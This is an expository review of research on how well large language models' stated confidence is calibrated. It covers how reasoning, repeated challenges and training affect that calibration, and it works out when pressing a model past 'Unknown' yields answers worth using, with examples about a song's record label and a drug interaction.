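Many commercial models do not reveal their output probabilities, so users often have only stated confidence, which tends to be worst calibrated on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that overconfidence grows with difficulty because stated confidence does not fall as fast as accuracy. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in four reasoning models across five datasets. Models tended to have higher expected calibration error on datasets where they were less accurate, with correlations ranging from −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −1 for an early Gemini reasoning model. Since models tend to abstain on harder questions, their stated confidence in recovered answers is probably too high.

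Researchers disagree about whether reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six open reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows results for two of the pairs on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and NonambigQA, which contains factual questions chosen to have one clear answer. Each cell gives the chat model's result first.

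| Chat model and reasoning model | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4 → 82.4 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64.0 → 57.0 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 71.8 → 72.7 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 51.7 → 49.1 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |

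Better accuracy cannot explain this, because both reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts on NonambigQA. Their ECE there was still about 0.2, so reasoning reduced overconfidence on harder questions but did not remove it.

The kind of reasoning seems to matter more than the amount. Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen to remove alternatives and changes of direction, leaving only the steps that supported its final answer. On TriviaQA its accuracy hardly changed, but its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning. A model under pressure to answer may well write this kind of one-sided argument, which is a bad sign for recovered answers. When the researchers showed the GLM-4 chat model three examples of reasoning that considered alternatives, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Neither ordinary step-by-step reasoning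 in the chat models nor making the reasoning models continue after they had finished reliably improved calibration.

Mei and colleagues varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned, and reached a less favourable conclusion. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 per cent and lowered the ECE by 5.5 per cent. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose by much more. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, accuracy is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

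These results are compatible, because Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning models with chat models, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. Some reasoning can bring up alternative answers, but further reasoning that does not find the right answer can raise the model's confidence in a wrong one. A user who recovers an answer by raising the reasoning effort therefore risks getting a wrong answer with higher confidence, particularly on obscure facts.

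Newer models can become overconfident in this way too. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for their confidence before and after they solved each problem. The later estimates were often better, but not for Claude on logic problems, where the ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and the AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. GPT-5.4's ECE on logic was already 0.483 before it solved the problems. Both models' confidence changed less on TriviaQA. The models in Ling and colleagues' experiments also over-abstained most on logic, so high confidence in a recovered proof is especially suspect.

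The wording of the reasoning can also affect confidence. When Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "maybe" from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, the model's ECE on TriviaQA rose to 0.109, although its AUROC improved. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that suppressing phrases linked to overconfidence improved calibration compared with normal reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that a stated probability may reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning was.

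Reasoning also changes which measure of confidence is best calibrated. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The probability of the answer was the best-calibrated of three measures in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset without reasoning, but agreement among repeated samples was best in 13 of 16 with reasoning. For InternVL3-9B on a set of visual maths problems, reasoning raised the ECE of the answer's probability from 0.047 to 0.200. This is probably because, once the model has written an argument for an answer, it gives that answer a high probability even if the argument is weak. Sampling the whole argument again avoids this problem but takes more compute.

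A fresh copy of the model can also check the reasoning for flaws and give a new confidence rating without changing the answer. Mei and colleagues found that this improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA. But it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its ratings between 90 and 95 per cent.

### Confidence after a challenge

If a model changes its answer after a challenge that contains no evidence, its confidence in the new answer should be low. A model that was 70 per cent sure of its original answer could be at most 30 per cent sure of any other, and the question "Are you sure?" gives it no good reason to revise those figures.

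*Geometric Parrots* (2026) found no such drop in vision-language models that answered questions about space and physics. The models often changed their answers after a second message, but no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1 in any condition. In one condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average fell from 0.982 to 0.978. Individual ratings may have changed more than the average, but with an average of 0.978, very few can have been low. The Gemini figures cover only 918 of 1,658 replies, because the rest lacked a valid confidence rating in at least one round.

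*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) describes a more encouraging case. The model's confidence grew while it kept its first answer despite the user's feedback, then dropped sharply when it switched to a wrong one. A user who saw such a drop would have reason to doubt the new answer. But this is a single example, and the two papers may have measured confidence differently.

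When the model first abstained, the user has no earlier confidence rating to compare with the recovered answer's. To get one, testers would need to ask for the model's best guess and its confidence in that guess before applying any pressure.

### Training for honest confidence

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that it encourages guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) changes the reward so that the model's confidence matters. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

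R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which is large when a model is confident and wrong, or right but unconfident. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p. For the recovered answers in the example, which have a 45 per cent chance of being right, stating 80 per cent earns 0.08 on average and stating 45 per cent earns about 0.20. Because stating q = p earns p² on average, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, is perfectly calibrated but earns zero.

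Unlike the penalties that Mohamadi and colleagues used, this reward does not teach a model to abstain. A guess with no chance of being right earns zero if the model gives it zero confidence, and any better guess earns something if the model's confidence matches its chance of being right. A model that learned to maximize this reward would answer every question and leave the user to decide which answers to use. That is a reasonable alternative to abstention if the user sees the stated confidence and considers it.

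In practice, a model may not try enough different confidence levels to learn from this reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models start with their confidence concentrated on a few values, which restricts what they can learn. Its remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model to use a wider range of values, with targets based on the model's own repeated attempts. This improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

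Such training can make errors much easier to spot. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that most errors had low confidence after training, and that confident errors became more than ten times rarer without a loss of accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as its final rating, while *CALIBER* (2026) trains separate estimates before and after reasoning. The earlier estimate is of whether the model can solve the question, which is closer to what the model needs when deciding whether to abstain. The later one is of whether this particular answer is right, which is closer to what a user needs when judging a recovered answer.

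Mohamadi and colleagues trained a maths model to state its confidence, which allows a rough check on withheld answers. Answers with less than 50 per cent confidence were right about 26 per cent of the time. The totals for the two thresholds imply that answers with between 50 and 91 per cent confidence were right about 90 per cent of the time. So the model was not overconfident in most of its withheld answers, and may have been too cautious. But every problem had a solution, the researchers chose the thresholds, and nobody pressed the model to answer.

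### Measuring confidence in recovered answers

None of these studies measures calibration on recovered answers alone. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), which tests the memory of vision-language models, comes close to the necessary design by asking the same questions under two scoring rules. Under the lenient rule, a right answer gains three points and a wrong one loses one, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 25 per cent sure. Under the strict rule, a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses four, which raises the threshold to 80 per cent. The study then splits the answers given under the lenient rule into those the model kept under the strict rule and those it withheld, and compares the accuracy of the two groups.

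A test of recovered answers could do the same for the model's confidence. It would first let the model abstain, then require an answer to every question and record the model's confidence in each. It would calculate ECE and AUROC separately for the questions the model had skipped and those it had answered, and check whether answers given with 80 per cent confidence were correct equally often in both groups. The test should include a known proportion of unanswerable questions. It should also exclude replies that ran out of space or used the wrong format, which *Good Memory Has ECC* counts as abstentions, because they do not show that the model was unsure.

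The push itself could distort the confidence rating. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) avoids this by using two prompts. It first tells the model to give its best short answer and not to abstain. It then shows the model the question and that answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the confidence from the probabilities of "True" and "False". Within the same conversation, Tran compares this kind of measure with stated confidence and the probability of the answer itself, which would show whether a push affects the three measures differently.

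The test would need many abstentions. With 40 recovered answers, of which 45 per cent are correct, the margin of error on accuracy is about 15 points either way. Chance gaps between confidence and accuracy also inflate the ECE, because it counts every gap as positive. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.06 on 40 answers with the same confidence, compared with 0.02 on 400. A set of 500 problems would therefore be too small for a model that rarely abstains, such as Gemini on FOLIO.

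## When a recovered answer is worth having

Whether to push a model past "Unknown" depends on how often the recovered answers are right and how harmful a wrong answer would be. In training, Mohamadi and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). For a batch of recovered answers, that chance is the recovery accuracy, m. Setting m equal to the threshold gives a break-even penalty of m/(1 − m), which is the number of right answers for each wrong one. If the penalty for an error is higher than that, abstaining is better.

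The table shows the rule applied to three accuracies from the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues and by Ling and colleagues, and to an invented accuracy of 11 per cent for obscure questions without answer options.

| Recovered answers | Recovery accuracy (%) | Break-even penalty | Accuracy corrected for guessing (%) | Break-even penalty after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, no options | 11 | 0.12 | – | – |
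| Gemma 3 27B, steered, four options | 51 | 1.0 | 34 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, four options | 60 | 1.5 | 46 | 0.9 |
| Three commercial models, two options | 66 | 1.9 | 32 | 0.5 |

The uncorrected figures are right for a user who has a list of options, since a lucky guess is as useful as any other correct answer. But they overstate what free-form questions would yield, because a model has no list to guess from. The questions that GPT-4o skipped came from SimpleQA, with options added. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on SimpleQA questions without options. It got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on 63.2 per cent. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it got 21.8 per cent right and 76.7 per cent wrong. The instruction added 61.7 points of definite answers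 but only 5.8 points of correct ones, so recovery accuracy was about 9 per cent and the break-even penalty about 0.1. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are different models, so the missing options explain only part of the gap between their results.

Unanswerable questions lower recovery accuracy further, from m to m(1 − u), where u is the share of abstentions that are on questions with no answer. With m at 66 per cent, accuracy falls to 53 per cent when u is a fifth and to 33 per cent when u is half, and the break-even penalty drops from 1.9 to 1.1 and then 0.5. For a user who considers an error as bad as a correct answer is good, pushing the model for an answer is no longer worthwhile once u exceeds about 24 per cent.

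An abstention may also have some value v above zero, for example if "Unknown" leads the user to check a reliable reference book. Pushing the model for an answer is then worthwhile only when m > (λ + v)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, increasing v from 0 to 0.3 raises the required accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent.

### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models set λ to zero, so any guess with a chance of being right is better than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who guess on hard exam questions. The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts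 is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers choose models and training methods by their scores on popular tests, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. They reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one might rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

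On SimpleQA, o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, answered 20.6 per cent of the questions correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. It gave more correct answers than GPT-5-mini but made about four times as many errors. If a correct answer earns one point, GPT-5-mini would rank higher under any penalty above 0.08 points per wrong answer.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. The best evidence for an effect comes from the maths models of Mohamadi and colleagues and from Tülu 3, where training that rewarded only correct answers discouraged abstention.

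Kalai and colleagues propose adding an "open rubric" to existing tests, which means stating the scoring rule in the question. The rule can either deduct a penalty λ for an error or give partial credit t = λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining. A penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75 per cent credit for abstaining, and under either rule the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses another equivalent scale, on which a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, so answering earns p − τ on average, where p is the probability of being right. None of these scales improves a model's estimate of p.

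An open rubric removes an ambiguity in ordinary tests, which don't specify whether a model should give its best guess when unsure. When the prompt asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than o4-mini, at 21.8 per cent against 20.2 per cent. But as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain whenever the prompt includes a scoring rule and still guess when it doesn't.

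### How often frontier models abstain

Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. The table gives the results when the prompt stated no scoring rule. The percentages of wrong answers and abstentions for these four models were calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

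| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Penalty at which always abstaining does as well | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 2.5 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 1.1 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 1.0 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 1.2 | 7 | 14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 0.8 | −5 | – |
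| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 | −56 | – |

Three of the four leading models hardly ever abstained, so prompting them past "Unknown" would recover very little. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent when it was instructed never to abstain. If it then answered everything, about 27 per cent of the recovered answers were right, which gives a break-even penalty of about 0.4.

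*AA-Omniscience* (2025) is another factual test that penalises errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs it and publishes an index that works like the net score, from −100 to 100. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, four of 40 models had positive scores, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest at 13.

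By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57 per cent correct. Its index could still be anywhere from 14, if all its other replies were wrong, to 57, if they were all abstentions. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. It answered 17 per cent of those questions wrongly and abstained on the rest. A model can have a low rate without being useful, since one that never answered would have a rate of zero. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1 per cent, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Developers have since released newer flagship models, and their abstention rates may differ.

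### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Stating a penalty of 1 improved the net scores of all four leading models. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

Models responded much less in other tests. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, on questions from school maths, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The models kept answering almost every question, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made no real difference. This may be partly because a model given only a penalty must work out the required confidence itself, whereas Kalai and colleagues'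 rule states it.

Wang and colleagues then applied the break-even rule themselves, discarding answers whose stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the average score of each of the ten models in their table. GPT-5-nano, for example, went from −0.688 to −0.004 on a rescaled measure. They conclude that the models have useful confidence signals but don't act on them. But all ten scores were still negative after the correction, and abstaining on every question would have scored zero. At these penalties, the models' stated confidence was too high for the rule to do better than abstaining, even when it was applied exactly.

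Models seem able to work out whether a bet is worth taking when they don't also have a question to answer. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested models from 2024 under a scoring rule that gave nothing for a correct answer and deducted a point for a wrong one. The models still answered most graduate-level science questions, abstaining on only 6 to 42 per cent. In a pure gambling version with no question to answer, they declined to bet 93 to 99 per cent of the time.

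A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold in its prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of four small open models, using trivia questions without answer options. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the models abstained on 20 per cent of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by less than one percentage point with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

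The extra line made the models abstain far too often. At the 50 per cent threshold, they answered only 7 per cent of the questions and got 82 per cent of those right. When told never to abstain, they got about 47 per cent of all the questions right, so roughly 45 per cent of the withheld answers would have been correct. The figure for GPT-5-mini was only 9 per cent, although neither set of questions had options. A user who has told a model to reply "I abstain" when unsure may therefore recover many correct answers by deleting that instruction.

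Moon also used a program, rather than the model, to decide which answers to release. The model answered every question and judged whether its answer was true, and the program adjusted that judgement to match accuracy on labelled examples. At the 50 per cent threshold, the program released 46 per cent of the answers, of which 71 per cent were right. It released 17 per cent at the 75 per cent threshold and 4 per cent at the 90 per cent threshold, so unlike the models, it released fewer answers as the stated stakes rose. But the labelled questions had to be similar to the ones being answered. After calibration on one trivia set, the program released too many answers on a set with more obscure subjects and, at the 75 per cent threshold, did worse than abstaining on every question.

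### What to do with an abstention

Pressing a model for an answer after it says "Unknown" suits only some of the reasons for abstaining. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Jingyu Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfuseBench, a test built around three causes of uncertainty: missing documents, limited ability and ambiguous questions. The system can search for missing documents, but only the user can clarify an ambiguous question. If the model lacks the ability, it may help to let it reason for longer or to pass the question to a stronger model or one that abstains less, as in the cascades of Mohamadi and colleagues.

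Current models are poor at telling these causes apart. On ConfuseBench, models, especially weaker ones, tended to attribute their uncertainty to ambiguous questions rather than their own limitations. Ling and colleagues found a similar bias in the models they tested, which labelled nearly all their abstentions "objectively unanswerable". A system that relies on the model's diagnosis will therefore ask users for clarification that won't help.

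The researchers propose having the model write a question about the source of its uncertainty, then check whether that question has a single answer. If a user asks who won the Open in 2015, the question "Do you mean golf or tennis?" has no single answer until the user chooses, so the system should ask it. If a user asks how old a company's founder was when she started it, the model may need her date of birth, which has one answer, so the system should look it up instead of asking the user.

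Retrieval is usually the best option when it succeeds, because it gives the model better evidence for its answer. But Tran's experiment showed that a retrieved sentence helps little unless it contains the answer. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model should still abstain.

A tentative answer with a stated confidence lets users apply their own λ. One user may act on an answer given with 30 per cent confidence that another would ignore. This works only if the stated confidence is roughly right and the user pays attention to it. Kalai and colleagues suggest withholding low-confidence answers from people who disregard warnings. Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions, so a developer should use labelled examples to adjust the confidence ratings before showing them to users.

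The remaining option is to treat the recovered answer as a candidate and check it. If a check passes a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the ratio of right to wrong among those that pass is

m/(1 − m) × s/f

A check that passes a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones multiplies the break-even penalty by s/f. For GPT-5-mini's recovered answers, a check that passes 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones would raise the break-even penalty from 0.1 to 0.9, and about 48 per cent of the answers that pass would be right.

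One easy check is to ask the model twice and withhold the answer if the two replies disagree. Kalai and colleagues tried this on their four leading models, without stating a scoring rule, and had each model judge whether its own replies agreed.

| Model | Correct / wrong with one reply (%) | Correct / wrong after the check (%) | Withheld answers that were correct (%) | Increase in break-even penalty |
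|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 | 61 / 9 | 34 | 2.7 times |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 | 42 / 14 | 19 | 2.7 times |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 | 36 / 15 | 29 | 2.3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 | 34 / 20 | 23 | 1.4 times |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for every correct one. But the models had given most of these answers freely, and the ratio may differ for recovered answers. The check also lets through any error the model makes consistently.

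*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) shows that agreement among a model's repeated answers can be misleading. The study tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, ten of which came with two contradictory sources. A program scored each answer on how often repeated samples agreed, how stable the answer was when the question was rephrased, and how many of its words appeared in the supplied text, then blocked answers with a low combined score. This check kept all ten answers to the ordinary answerable questions, whereas GPT-4o lost one of them when it was instead instructed to abstain if evidence was insufficient. But even with the check, GPT-4o still answered seven of the ten questions with contradictory sources. It passed every part of the check by consistently repeating one source. An independent check needs something that doesn't share the model's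 mistake, such as another source, a calculation or a person who knows the subject.

### A record label and a drug interaction

Suppose someone making a playlist asks which label released an obscure song, and the model says it doesn't know. Finding the label without help would take six minutes, and checking a suggestion takes one. A correct suggestion therefore saves five minutes, while a wrong one wastes a minute, so λ is 0.2 and pushing saves time on average when recovery accuracy is above 17 per cent. Even at these low stakes, whether to push depends on the model. A push saves about 37 seconds on average at Claude Opus 4.5's estimated 27 per cent accuracy, but wastes nearly half a minute at GPT-5-mini's 9 per cent.

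When a question has only a few answer choices and a wrong answer loses little, a tester should simply remove the option to abstain. Wu and colleagues tested a rule that gave four points for a right answer to a four-choice question and took away one for a wrong answer. Blind guessing earns points on average under this rule, so a model should never abstain. Yet the models sometimes did, and their average scores were slightly lower than when the prompt mentioned neither the scoring rule nor the option to abstain.

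Suppose a nurse asks whether a patient can safely take two drugs together, and the model abstains. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses eight, pushing for an answer is worthwhile only when more than 89 per cent of recovered answers are right. If the nurse insists on yes or no, and the model does as well as the commercial models did on logic problems, 66 per cent of its answers will be right. If a fifth of these questions have no settled answer, that falls to 53 per cent, and each push loses 3.2 points on average. Even the highest accuracy in Ling and colleagues' experiment, 83.4 per cent for one model on one dataset, would be too low.

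Wu and colleagues used the same eight-to-one penalty on medical exam questions. Six models averaged −0.57 points per question when they were told the penalty and allowed to abstain. Using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision raised the average to −0.16, still worse than abstaining on every question. GPT-4o improved from 0.16 to 0.48, but exam questions always include the correct answer among the options and contain the facts needed to choose it.

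The nurse's question may not contain those facts. If the answer depends on the doses or the patient's kidney function, the system should ask about them. If the question is complete, the system should consult a current drug reference. It could still show the model's candidate answer to a pharmacist, but the pharmacist's check would have to pass right answers at least seven times as often as wrong ones before anyone could act on the result. In Kalai and colleagues' test, asking the same model twice improved the ratio of right to wrong answers by a factor of at most 2.7, well below the seven needed here.

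A single λ also doesn't distinguish between the two possible errors. A wrong "yes" could injure the patient, while a wrong "no" may only delay a dose until someone checks. A recovered "no" might therefore justify waiting for the pharmacist, even though a recovered "yes" from the same model would not justify giving the drugs.
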